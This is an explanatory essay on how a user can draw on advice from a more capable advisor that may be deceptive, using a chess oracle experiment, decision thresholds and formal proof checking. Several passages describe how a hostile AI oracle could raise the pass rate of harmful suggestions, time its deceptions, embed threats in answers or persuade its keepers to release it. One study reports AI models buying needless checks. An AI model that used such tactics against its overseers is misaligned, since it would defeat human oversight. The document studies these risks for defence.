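# Selective trust: following an advisor only when its suggestions pass the user's own check

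## The problem of advice from a source that may be hostile

Selective trust is a policy for using advice from a source that knows more than the user and may want the user to fail. The user follows a suggestion only when it passes the user's own check, and otherwise acts as if no advice had come. A patient whose surgeon earns more by operating faces a mild form of the problem. In the severe form, which comes from research on AI safety, the advisor is far more capable than the user and may be an enemy. A game of chess illustrates the severe form well.

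*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) describes a chess game between two people in which one gets private advice from a program that plays far better than either of them. Chance decides at the start whether the program is an honest advisor, whose suggestions are always meant to help the player win, or a deceptive one, whose suggestions are always meant to make the player lose while hiding that aim. The player knows the odds but not which program is giving the advice. The deceptive program suggests moves that seem reasonable enough to follow but lower the player's chance of winning. Miller and colleagues set the odds so that a player who followed every suggestion would do worse than one who ignored them all, which leaves open whether any policy does better than ignoring them.

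The player's options depend on the default action, which is what the user would do without advice. In chess, this is the move the player would have made alone. Under blanket trust, the player makes every move the program suggests. Under blanket rejection, the player always makes the default move and does exactly as well as a player with no program. Selective trust means checking each suggested move, playing it if it seems sound, and otherwise making the default move. The check may be crude, perhaps only reading three moves ahead and counting the pieces.

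A user's check can fail by passing a harmful suggestion, which is a false acceptance, or by blocking a good one, which is a false rejection. Suppose the program suggests that Black's queen take an undefended pawn deep in White's territory. The player looks ahead, sees a free pawn and takes it, but four moves later the queen is trapped and lost. This is a false acceptance. In a false rejection, the program might suggest giving up a rook for no visible return. The sacrifice forces checkmate in nine moves, but the player cannot see that far and castles instead. Strong players can make this error too, since perfect play in endgames that computers have solved completely can look weird to humans, as Miller and colleagues point out. A false acceptance is the more harmful error because it leaves the user worse off than having no advisor, which a false rejection does not.

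A user who rejects every suggestion never accepts a bad one, but also loses every good move the program would have offered. Keren (2026) measured how much such moves can help in a study of cheating, *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* Keren set two copies of the chess program Stockfish to play like a human somewhat past the beginner stage (a rating of 1500), then let full-strength Stockfish, which is stronger than the world champion, choose a few moves for White. With a win counting 1 and a draw 0.5, White averaged about 0.51 without help. One well-timed move from the stronger program raised the average to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. Nearly all of the gain came from timing. One move at a random moment left the average at 0.51, and five random moves raised it only to 0.585.

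Keren's helper was honest and White always obeyed it, so these figures measure the value of advice to a user who already knows that the advisor is honest. They also suggest how vulnerable a user without that knowledge is. If a game depends on one or two decisions, a deceptive advisor only needs the user to accept one or two bad suggestions, and it can give good advice for the rest of the game. The weaker program was also unlikely to find the moves that gained White most on its own, and a player of that strength might well not see the point of them even when someone else suggested them.

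### Where the question came from

The chess game is motivated by a proposal to make powerful AI safe by building it as an "oracle", a system that can only answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined various methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The reason, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) explain in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, is that even a perfectly confined AI can affect the world through its answers. A capable enough system could pretend to be benevolent, bribe or blackmail the people who question it, or give answers whose distant consequences lead to its release.

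Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the idea that a machine built to answer questions has no aims of its own and so no reason to deceive anybody. He argued that to find good answers, the system must decide what to learn and how to think, and that it needs goals to do so. *Superintelligence 15*, an online guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), reproduces the passage. The question is still disputed. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) discusses the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a design without agency that pairs a model of the world with a machine for answering questions. It also cites a 2012 argument against relying on isolation, which holds that confining an AI offers little safety if the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with its users' goals.

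People may be able to use a source's answers without trusting it, even if nobody can be sure that it is harmless. According to the same guide, Bostrom's book allows that an oracle might still be useful if its goals differ from the user's. Paul Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, had earlier imagined an extreme case, in which an enormously intelligent genie that wants to destroy human civilisation sits in a bottle behind a filter that the owner controls. The owner could ask it for things that a machine can verify automatically, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof's validity would not depend on the genie's intentions. But Christiano saw that a valid proof might also contain an encoded threat that tricks the reader into giving the genie more influence. He devised a scheme of rewards and one-bit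 answers to prevent this, which does not work, as a note in the post itself acknowledges.

Sixteen years later the example came true, though without the hostility. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checkers on an inert copy so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere. This procedure made sense without any suspicion that Claude had sabotaged the proof, and it would have needed little change if someone had suspected that.

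### What the chess experiment was meant to find out

Most advice can't be checked the way a proof can. In the middle of a chess game, for example, no checker can certify a suggested move, so the player has to rely on judgement. Chess programs already far outplay people, so researchers can use chess to study a superhuman advisor without first building a dangerous one.

Miller and colleagues plan to use four AI players: the user, an honest advisor, a deceptive advisor and the opponent. They would learn by playing, like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess from the rules alone. Before each move, the advisor would send a message containing one move, several moves, or moves with reasons, depending on the version. The user and opponent would start out equally strong, so that any benefit from the advice would show up in the results. The opponent would get no information about the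 advisors during training, because people will probably first ask a powerful AI about the natural world, which does not adapt to their having an advisor. The user would commit to a move before hearing the advice, and could then only keep it or switch to one the advisor proposed. This would record the user's default action for each move and show whether the user follows the advice.

Once the advisor programs exist, people can play the role of the user. (*Deception Chess* later tested a simpler version, with one honest and two deceptive people as advisors.) Both programs then have a harder job. The deceptive advisor has to know which bad moves look good to a person, which takes more than chess skill. If it suggests strong moves to win the player's confidence, the player may reach a position good enough to win without further help. The honest advisor cannot simply suggest the best move, because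 the player may mistake an odd-looking move for sabotage. It may have to settle for moves whose strength the player can see.

Miller and colleagues wanted to know which policy the user would end up with. If the best policy were to ignore all advice, that would be bad news for any plan to use a powerful AI that people do not trust. The result could also be a matter of degree, since a user who stops listening once the chance of an honest advisor drops below 40% is worse news than one who keeps listening down to 20%. If the best policy were to follow only comprehensible advice, then researchers might focus on making advice comprehensible. Miller and colleagues also hoped to learn how much the length of the messages matters and how much it helps to be able to ask the advisor questions. In a shorter workshop version, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) write that if players cannot make reasonable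 use of such advisors, the whole oracle approach becomes less likely to be useful.

That inference seems too broad. Failure in chess would be good evidence about advice that a user can only judge by eye, but weak evidence about advice that comes with a mechanical test. For the same reason, comprehensibility may be too narrow a target. The mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof (International Business Times Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), yet it passed its check within a day. The user needs some way to tell a sound suggestion from a harmful one. Understanding the suggestion is the most familiar way, and in chess it may be the only one available.

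Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their approach offers no useful training against an AI that could "hack its human controllers' brains" and get them to act against their own interest. This is a major limit, because selective trust assumes that the user's judgement remains their own. An advisor that can only name a chess move has little opportunity to manipulate the player. It has more if it can give reasons, and more still if it can converse freely. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal experiments in which one person played a confined AI and tried to persuade another to let it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. Unlike the chess proposal, their model therefore does not rely on the reader's judgement. It assumes that at least one of the answers available to the AI always leads to its escape, so safety has to come from the AI's incentives or from a short list of permitted answers.

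Miller and colleagues warn that developers who learn to outwit a chess advisor might conclude that they could safely handle a far more general one. They would like the experiment repeated in other games, including games of chance and games with hidden information. They also suggest testing advisors whose aims conflict only partly with the user's, such as one whose sole goal is to capture the opponent's queen. If the same policy worked across many such settings, that would be some reason to expect it to work in others. Building deceptive advisors is also risky, because one that learned to hide flaws in simulated bridges would produce plans that could fool a real engineer.

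### Judging the suggestion and judging the advisor

A player deciding whether to make the suggested move can examine the move itself or consider which program is likely to have sent it. These checks require different evidence and fail in different situations, though both are easily lumped together as "trust".

A user can judge a suggestion on its merits, whoever made it. The Lean checkers did this, and so does a player who reads a few moves ahead. Miller and colleagues give a clear example in which the user picks the inputs of a mathematical function and receives the output as a payoff. If the user can easily compute the output, a deceptive advisor can at worst waste a little time. However, users can judge only the suggestions that their own skill and tools allow them to check. As the skill gap (how much better the advisor is than the user) grows, the user can check fewer of the advisor's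 best suggestions.

A user who can judge whether the advisor is honest can act on suggestions without understanding them. A player convinced that the program was honest could make the baffling rook sacrifice without seeing why it works. The user has to judge the advisor by its behaviour, which helps only if honest and deceptive advisors behave differently. Game theorists call this separating, and call it pooling when the two behave alike and the user cannot tell them apart. The honest advisor looks for a suggestion that a deceptive one would not or could not make. The deceptive advisor tries to copy it or, better still, to stage a false separation that leaves the user certain but wrong. The user cannot rely on what the advisor says about itself, because a deceptive advisor can say anything that an honest one can. Miller and colleagues use two small games with prizes behind doors to show that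 separation sometimes succeeds and is sometimes impossible.

The user's judgements of the suggestion and of the advisor affect each other. Suppose the user of the mathematical function can only estimate its output, and a suggested input looks slightly better than the default. If the suggestion had been drawn at random, the user should take it. But an honest advisor would probably have picked something much better than it looks, and a deceptive one something much worse, so the user has to weigh the slight visible advantage together with the odds of facing each advisor. A player who spots the trap in a suggested move in time also learns which program is sending the advice, and Miller and colleagues expect that player to stop listening to it.

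## When filtering beats trusting everything or ignoring everything

Whether a user should filter advice, trust all of it or ignore all of it comes down to a short calculation with five numbers. Let p be the chance that the advisor is honest. Following an honest suggestion gains the user G over the default action, and following a deceptive one loses L. The check passes a fraction h of honest suggestions and a fraction d of deceptive ones, so d is the rate of false acceptance and 1 − h is the rate of false rejection. The default action itself counts as 0. The average results per suggestion are then:

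- blanket trust: pG − (1 − p)L
- selective trust: phG − (1 − p)dL
- blanket rejection: 0

Filtering keeps a share h of the possible gain and a share d of the possible loss. It beats ignoring the advisor when phG is larger than (1 − p)dL, which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) > (d/h)(L/G).

The left side is the odds that the advisor is honest, so a chance of 0.75 means odds of 3. Blanket trust beats filtering when the good suggestions that the check would throw away are worth more than the harm it would prevent, which happens when

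p/(1 − p) > ((1 − d)/(1 − h))(L/G).

Suppose that good advice gains 10 and bad advice loses 20, and that the check passes half of the honest suggestions and a tenth of the deceptive ones. The user should then reject every suggestion when p is below about 0.29 (odds of 0.4), filter when p is between 0.29 and 0.78, and trust every suggestion when p is above about 0.78 (odds of 3.6). At p = 0.5, trusting every suggestion loses an average of 5 per suggestion, while filtering gains 1.5.

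In the chess game that Miller and colleagues describe, obeying is worse than ignoring. With these numbers, that means p is below two thirds, and filtering is the best of the three policies whenever p is also above 0.29. This lower threshold is the point at which a user stops listening, which Miller and colleagues wanted to measure. If L is twice G, a user who stops listening when p falls below 40% has a check that passes honest suggestions three times as often as deceptive ones. To keep listening until p falls to 20%, the user would need a check that passes honest suggestions eight times as often.

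Even a weak check gives filtering some range in which it wins, as long as it passes honest suggestions more often than deceptive ones. With h at 0.5 and d at 0.4, the range runs only from about 0.62 to 0.71. When h equals d, the check can't tell honest suggestions from deceptive ones. Both thresholds then meet at odds of L/G, and the user should either trust everything or ignore everything.

The formula overstates the value of filtering because it gives every honest suggestion the same value G, whether or not it passes the user's check. The suggestions a user can't understand are often the valuable ones, like a rook sacrifice that leads to a distant checkmate. Suppose that honest suggestions that pass are worth 6 and those that fail are worth 14, so the average is still 10. The range where filtering is the best choice then shrinks at both ends, but it still runs from 0.40 to 0.72.

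### Passing the check as evidence

The thresholds are easier to understand in terms of evidence. A suggestion that passes the check multiplies the odds that the advisor is honest by h/d, which is 5 in the example, and one that fails multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − d), which is about 0.56. A user who starts at even odds should think the advisor 83% likely to be honest after a pass and 36% likely after a failure. Following a suggestion is worthwhile when the odds exceed L/G, which is 2 in the example, or a probability of about 67%. Filtering is therefore the right policy exactly when the odds would be above L/G after a pass and below it after a failure.

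Psychologists use the same rule to describe how an observer should decide whether a faint signal is present. According to NYU lecture slides on signal detection theory, the observer should say yes when the evidence for a signal is strong enough, given the prior odds against one and the relative values of the two correct answers.

Doctors have worked with both thresholds for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) considers a physician who can withhold treatment, treat at once, or run an imperfect test and treat only if it is positive. It derives a probability of disease below which the physician should withhold treatment and a higher one above which the physician should treat without testing. The test is worth running only between the two. A sick patient corresponds to an honest advisor, because those are the cases where treating or following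 helps. Here h is the share of sick patients that the test detects, and d is the share of healthy patients that it wrongly flags. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formulas as those above, with different letters.

Their review also suggests that people's own thresholds differ from the calculated ones. For tuberculosis that does not show up under the microscope, calculations based on the benefits and harms of treatment put the threshold at a 2–3% probability of disease, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. One of several explanations de Rooij and colleagues offer is that doctors consider a death caused by unneeded treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. Similarly, a user who fears hostile advice may well mind a loss inflicted by a hidden enemy more than a missed gain of the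 same size. That amounts to a larger L, which is not irrational in itself, so two users with the same check and the same estimate of p can reasonably adopt different policies.

### A worse check, and one that costs something

If the check passes a fifth of deceptive suggestions instead of a tenth, the range for filtering narrows to between 0.44 and 0.76. Almost all of the change is at the lower end, where the user is choosing between filtering and ignoring, because doubling d doubles the harm that gets through. The upper end, where the user is choosing between filtering and trusting, moves little because the check still stops 80% of deceptive suggestions, down from 90%.

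Checking also takes time or money. If the user spends some on every suggestion examined, whether or not it passes, filtering becomes less worthwhile while the other two policies are unaffected, so the range where filtering is best narrows at both ends. The ranges for the running example are below, with the amount spent per check in the same units as G and L.

| Deceptive suggestions passed (d) | Cost per check | Filtering is best for p between |
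|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.29 and 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.44 and 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.43 and 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.56 and 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 2 | no value of p |

The last row illustrates a general limit. Filtering gains the most over the better of the other two policies when those two are equally good, at p = L/(G + L). That gain is (h − d)GL/(G + L), so a check that costs this much or more is never worth making. In the example, the limit is 2.67 when d is 0.1 and 2 when d is 0.2.

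A real test can cross that limit. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated the thresholds for rural Burkina Faso, putting a money value on each death averted. For children under five in the dry season, a free test would be worth using when the probability of malaria was between 0.08% and 3.1%. At the test's actual cost of €0.71, the range shrank to between 1.0% and 2.8%. Malaria accounted for 3.2% of fevers that season, just above that range, so the test wasn't worth using for a typical child. In the rainy season, when malaria accounted for 63% of fevers, the test would have had to cost €0.44 or less to be worth using at any probability. Bisoffi and colleagues concluded that a young child with a fever should get treatment without a test.

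Even an accurate check is worthless if its result could not change what the user does. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven AI models simulated jobs with unreliable partners and computed the best action at every step. In 32 of the scenarios, the best choice was to skip an available test of a partner's work. Six of the seven models still bought tests in these scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 could not have improved later decisions even if they had been free. In one scenario, six of the models bought a test that cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

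Checking too little does more harm than checking too much, though. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts for ordinary errors and can choose how long to look. Suppose a mistake takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, but wastes ten hours of work if missed. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain a mistake, so blanket trust makes sense only when over 99% of drafts are free of mistakes. A worker who thinks mistakes are ten times rarer than they are can lose 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the later damage, while one who thinks they are ten times more common loses about 7.

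Lijo also tested over-trust in an AI reviewer that checked AI-written business briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made errors at a tenth of its true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

In the chess-style example, overestimating p also does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose p is really 0.5, d is 0.1 and the check is free. A user who believes p is 0.2 ignores the advisor and forgoes a gain of 1.5 per suggestion. A user who believes p is 0.8 follows everything and ends up 6.5 worse off than by filtering. Users are unlikely to know p precisely, so this is a practical argument for filtering even when their best estimate is somewhat above the upper threshold.

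### Following advice that the user cannot check

A user who has no check can only follow every suggestion or ignore every suggestion. Following is better when p exceeds L/(G + L), and this threshold can be low. Miller and colleagues give an example with N doors, one of which hides a prize. The advisor knows which door it is, the user does not, and the user can open only one. An honest advisor names the right door and a deceptive one names a wrong door, so a user who follows wins with probability p. A user who picks at random wins with probability 1/N, so following is better whenever p is greater than 1/N. With ten doors and an advisor that is 80% likely to be deceptive, following still doubles the user's chances, from 10% to 20%.

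This result fits the general formula. The default is worth 1/N of a prize, so the user can lose only 1/N by following deceptive advice but gains 1 − 1/N by following honest advice. L/(G + L) is therefore 1/N. The user should listen even to an advisor that is probably deceptive, because the user has so little to lose.

The user could also treat the suggestion as a warning and open one of the other doors. That wins only if the advisor is deceptive, and then only if the user happens to choose the right door from the N − 1 that remain, so the chance is (1 − p)/(N − 1). Following beats this when

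p > (1 − p)/(N − 1).

Multiplying out gives pN > 1, which is p > 1/N again. The threshold is therefore unchanged, but below it, avoiding the named door now does slightly better than guessing. With ten doors and p at 0.05, avoiding wins 10.6% of the time against 10% for a guess. The gain is tiny because the advisor has ruled out only one of the nine wrong doors. *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence*, a page on the rationality forum LessWrong, makes the general point that reversing a bad answer rarely produces a good one. With only two doors, however, a reliable liar is as useful as an honest advisor, because the user can choose the other door.

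Even the tiny gain disappears if the deceptive advisor expects the user to avoid its suggestions, because it can then sometimes name the right door. With ten doors and p at 0.05, it needs to do so only one time in nineteen to make any suggestion correct exactly 10% of the time, so the user learns nothing from it. This is a mild case of a standard result in the theory of "cheap talk", meaning messages that don't directly affect either side's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains that when the interests of sender and receiver are completely opposed, the receiver can do no better in equilibrium than if the messages were meaningless. (In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.) When p is above 1/N, the deceptive advisor can't protect itself this way. The user is going to follow the suggestion, so naming the right door would only help the user. The deceptive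 advisor therefore keeps naming wrong doors, and the user keeps winning with probability p.

A nearly lost chess game works in much the same way. Suppose the player has a 2% chance of winning alone, honest advice would raise it to 30%, and deceptive advice would lower it to zero. The player should follow blindly if p is above 2/30, or about 7%. In an even game, where honest advice might raise the chance from 50% to 99%, the player should do so only if p is above 50%. Doctors' thresholds show the same pattern. De Rooij and colleagues review a study of patients with HIV in which doctors would treat a stable patient for suspected tuberculosis of the lungs only once its probability reached 70–80%, but their threshold was close to zero for an unstable patient who might have tuberculous meningitis.

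Miller and colleagues regard such positions as a nuisance, because a player who follows advice out of desperation doesn't show how to handle an untrustworthy advisor. They suggest recording the player's own estimate of the chance of winning and comparing it with whether the player changes moves on advice. They also suggest a version of the board game go in which the player tries to maximise the final score and so almost always has more to lose. The second suggestion is more relevant outside games. A chess player can't do worse than lose, but a company on the edge of bankruptcy can still end up with debts, lawsuits and injured customers. People in trouble often feel they have nothing left to lose, and a hostile advisor would have reason to encourage that feeling.

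### Why attractive advice is rarely worth what it seems

So far the check has only passed or failed a suggestion, but often the user can also roughly estimate how good a suggestion is. Acting directly on these estimates causes problems even when no adversary is involved. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one that looks best should expect disappointment, because that option's estimate is probably too high. In the paper's example, reproduced on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

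Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior knowledge about the options, which pulls extreme estimates towards more typical values. The best way to correct for the selection depends on the decision-maker's goal. *Valuing Winners* (2026), for instance, distinguishes valuing a selected winner accurately from minimising regret.

Advice from an uncertain source needs a different correction, because the advisor knows the true values and chooses which option to suggest. Suppose three options each look 0.5 better than the default after the user has corrected the estimates, and their true values vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. An option picked at random would be worth 0.5 on average. An honest advisor picks the best of the three, worth about 1.35 on average, while a deceptive one picks the worst, worth about −0.35. The user should therefore follow the suggestion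 only if p, the probability that the advisor is honest, is above roughly 0.2.

With a hundred such options, the honest suggestion is worth about 3 and the deceptive one about −2, so the user needs p to be above 0.4. The visible advantage has little effect on the decision. If all hundred options looked twice as good, the required p would fall only to 0.3. The same gap between honest and deceptive suggestions arises with the mathematical function that Miller and colleagues describe, when the user can only estimate its output. A cautious user might pull the estimate back towards the average, say from 0.5 to 0.3, as one would for an innocent error. This does not solve the problem, because the likely values lie in two separate clumps and the average falls between them.

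How good a suggestion looks is still evidence about whether the advisor is honest. If honest advisors make suggestions that look this good five times as often as deceptive advisors do, the user should multiply the odds of honesty by five, then weigh the likely gain from following the suggestion against the likely loss. In many settings the ratio may well be smaller, because deceptive advisors have an incentive to make their suggestions look good, while some of the best honest suggestions look strange. A suggestion that looks excellent may then be little or no evidence of honesty, and could even be evidence of deception.

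### When the advisor can change the numbers

All of these thresholds treat d and L as fixed. That is reasonable for a malaria test, since the parasite isn't trying to fool the test. A deceptive advisor can tailor its suggestions to pass the user's check, which raises d, and can choose when to deceive, which raises L. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives a simple model of the first problem. The decision-maker treats a recommendation as an honest measurement with a known amount of random error and gives it a fixed weight. The advisor knows the weight and picks whatever recommendation will move the final decision closest to its own target. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed the timing problem: when someone with a reputation for reliability does best to exploit it.

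The lower threshold depends on d and L only through their product, so the advisor can raise it by increasing whichever is easier. In the running example, if the advisor learns to get half of its harmful suggestions past the check instead of a tenth, the threshold below which the user should ignore it rises from 0.29 to 0.67. The threshold rises by the same amount if the check works as well as before but the advisor saves its harmful suggestions for decisions where they lose the user 100 instead of 20. Suppose a user measured d and L on ordinary suggestions and chose to filter at p = 0.5. In the first case, the user would now lose an average of 2.5 per suggestion. In the second, the user would lose the same average amount on each high-stakes decision, if honest advice there still gains only 10. The earlier measurements would not reveal either change, so a user facing such an advisor may do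 better to limit the worst possible loss than to estimate the average one.

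## What a user can check, and whether checking is easier than producing

How far an advisor can raise d, the share of harmful suggestions that pass, depends on what the user can check. Miller and colleagues distinguish three cases in their game of picking inputs for a mathematical function. In the easy case, the user can compute every output. In the hard case, the user can only estimate the outputs, like a chess player in the middle of a game. In the intermediate case, the user can compute the output for some inputs but not others. An honest advisor can still help this user, probably by looking for the best input among those the user can compute.

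An advisor can be valuable even when the user can evaluate every option, because checking an answer can be much faster than finding one. If testing one input takes a second and there are a trillion inputs, trying them all would take about 32,000 years, but testing the advisor's suggestion takes only a second. In a solved chess endgame, however, a player with the complete tables doesn't need an advisor, because the table used to check a move also shows the best one.

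### The price of keeping to what the user can check

A user who can evaluate only some suggestions can reject the rest. This user never does worse than the default action, apart from the time spent checking, but misses good advice that is too hard to evaluate.

How much a user loses by considering only the options they can evaluate depends on how the options' values are spread. Suppose there are a thousand options whose values follow a bell curve centred on the value of the default. The best of them is on average 3.2 standard deviations better than the default. If the user can evaluate only a hundred, picked at random, the best of those is on average 2.5 standard deviations better. If they can evaluate only ten, or 1% of the options, the best is 1.5 better, which is still almost half of the possible gain.

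Selective trust may well work less well on real problems. If one option is far more valuable than all the others, as a cure for a disease might be, a user who can evaluate only one option in ten will miss it nine times out of ten. The odds are even worse if the best options also tend to be the hardest to understand. Keren's chess experiment suggests that they do, since the weaker program was unlikely to find the moves that would have helped it most.

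Good advice can be lost because the user rejects it or because the advisor never offers it. A rejected suggestion leaves a record, so the user can return to it with more knowledge or a better tool. When an honest advisor offers only suggestions that the user can understand, nobody finds out what it held back. The user could ask for the other suggestions on a separate list and act on none of them for now. That would show roughly how much good advice the rule excludes, but it would also give a deceptive advisor more chances to tempt the user into breaking the rule.

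### Guarantees from a prover that nobody trusts

Computer scientists have studied since the 1980s how a weak reasoner can learn from a powerful one that may be lying. In the model that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, called an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier can do only a modest amount of computation, but can ask questions and toss coins. Two properties make the procedure trustworthy:

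- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts with high probability.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with only a low probability, whatever the prover does.

These probabilities play the same roles as h and d in the earlier calculation. The d of a medical test is an average over the patients who took it, but soundness limits d "whatever the prover does", so a deceptive advisor can't raise it above that limit by studying the check.

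In a standard example, a colour-blind user has two balls that look identical to them, and the advisor claims that the balls are different colours. The user hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours do differ, an honest advisor always answers correctly. If the colours are the same, even the most intelligent advisor can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Here h is 1 and d is about one in a million, so a user who thinks the advisor is as likely to be deceptive as honest should filter unless the loss from accepting a false claim is about a million times the gain from accepting a true one.

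Repetition makes a randomized check more reliable because each coin toss is independent of the last. It can turn a slim gap between completeness and soundness into near certainty, and *The QMA Singularity* describes research on how far this method can reduce error when the verifier has a quantum computer. Repetition helps human judgement much less, because a chess player who overlooks the flaw in a move will often miss it on a second look for the same reason.

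The method also works for claims that the verifier could never settle alone. Suppose the prover states the sum of a polynomial in 50 variables over every way of setting each variable to 0 or 1. That sum has about 10¹⁵ terms. The verifier can test it as follows, doing all the arithmetic modulo a prime number of about a billion:

1. The verifier asks for the sum with the first variable left open. This is a polynomial in one variable, and its values at 0 and 1 should add up to the stated total.
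2. The verifier picks a random value for that variable, works out what the rest of the sum should now be, and repeats the question for the next variable.
3. After 50 rounds every variable has a value, and the verifier computes the original polynomial once to see whether the last answer was right.

If the stated total is false, the prover has to give a false polynomial in the first round to match it. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so the true and false polynomials will almost certainly differ at the verifier's random value, leaving the prover with another false claim to defend. The prover's chance of avoiding detection over all 50 rounds is below one in a million.

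In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it takes an astronomical amount of time. ("Modest" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) These problems include deciding who wins a chess-like game on a board of any size, if the rules limit the number of moves. So in principle, a hostile program could prove to a weak player that a certain move wins.

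No existing chess program could give such a proof for an ordinary middlegame position. The prover needs exact facts about the whole tree of possible games to answer the verifier's questions, and chess programs have only very good estimates. The theory covers claims that an advisor can prove, but much of the useful advice in chess, medicine or business consists of claims that a good advisor tends to get right without being able to prove them.

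Even when a quick check exists, it may save little work. Suppose an advisor supplies C as the product of two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B. The user can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. It exposes a wrong C at least half the time and takes about n² steps. Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the work of multiplying matrices grows as n to the power 9/4. Checking C is therefore provably easier than producing it, but when n is 10,000, producing it takes only about ten times as many steps, ignoring constants.

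Most researchers believe that the gap between checking a solution and finding one is vastly larger for many puzzles and scheduling problems. Whether they are right depends on whether P equals NP, which was still an open question when Aaronson (2026) discussed it on 20 November in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

### Formal proof as a filter

A formal proof gives the reader a similar guarantee without questions and answers. The author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules, no matter who wrote the proof.

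Mathematicians were using formal proof checks long before they had to deal with powerful AI. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct. The blog also describes how Tom Hales turned to formal proof to convince the world that his proof of the Kepler conjecture was correct, while Peter Scholze did so to convince himself of a result of his own.

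On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI proofs of 372 results. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is intractable. The next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he was "pretty sure" the proof was right because it came with a Lean certificate, though apparently no human had understood it yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help.

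She then spent weeks on the proof with Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and several other experts, also using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that by the end of October she probably understood it as well as anyone did. Experts could therefore rely on the theorem weeks before they could follow the argument. A check that allows this is close to ideal for a user who only needs to know whether the statement is true.

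The record so far supports this kind of filtering. OpenAI's release contained 722 manuscripts, only some of which had Lean proofs. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI later withdrew three, none of which had Lean proofs. Aaronson noted that by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result that had a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. A reader who accepted only certified results would have avoided all of those errors, but would also have set aside every correct result that nobody had formalised.

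### What the certificate leaves for people to check

A Lean certificate shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms. The reader still has to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. If a definition of "prime" accidentally applied to no number, every claim about all primes would be true because there would be none. Lean's standard library also sets any number divided by zero equal to zero, so a formula containing a fraction can mean something a mathematician would not expect. The reader also has to check that the author has not added convenient axioms or used "sorry", Lean's keyword for a step left unproved.

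Checking that a formal version matches the original problem is usually far less work than checking the proof, but it can be hard. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the forces between particles, and one of the Millennium Prize problems requires, in part, a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined. OpenAI's proof of this part has about a million lines of Lean. Five physicists checked that the formal version corresponded to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

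*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes the kind of existence that OpenAI proved, unless other properties come with it. The dispute is about which question the theorem answers, so running the kernel again can't settle it. A deceptive advisor would have good reason to offer a valid proof of a statement slightly different from the one the user needs.

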